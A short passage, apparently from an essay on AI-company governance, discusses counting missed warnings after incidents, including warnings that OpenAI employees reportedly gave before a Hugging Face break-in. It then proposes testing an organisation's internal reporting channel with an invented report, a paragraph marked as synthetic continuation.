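Missed warnings may be the most revealing measure, because counting them includes people who never used the official channel. After each serious incident, investigators would ask everyone on the project whether they had seen it coming, whom they told, and why they went no further. Two OpenAI employees reportedly gave warnings before the Hugging Face break-in. A count of reports received would either omit those warnings or include them as evidence that the channel was working.

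An organisation can also test its reporting channel before an incident occurs. With the board's knowledge, an auditor could submit a realistic but invented report and time the response. For the chatbot company, the report might describe a dangerous fault in a product due to launch in six weeks. If the report took more than six weeks to reach someone who could delay the launch, the company would know that its channel was too slow.
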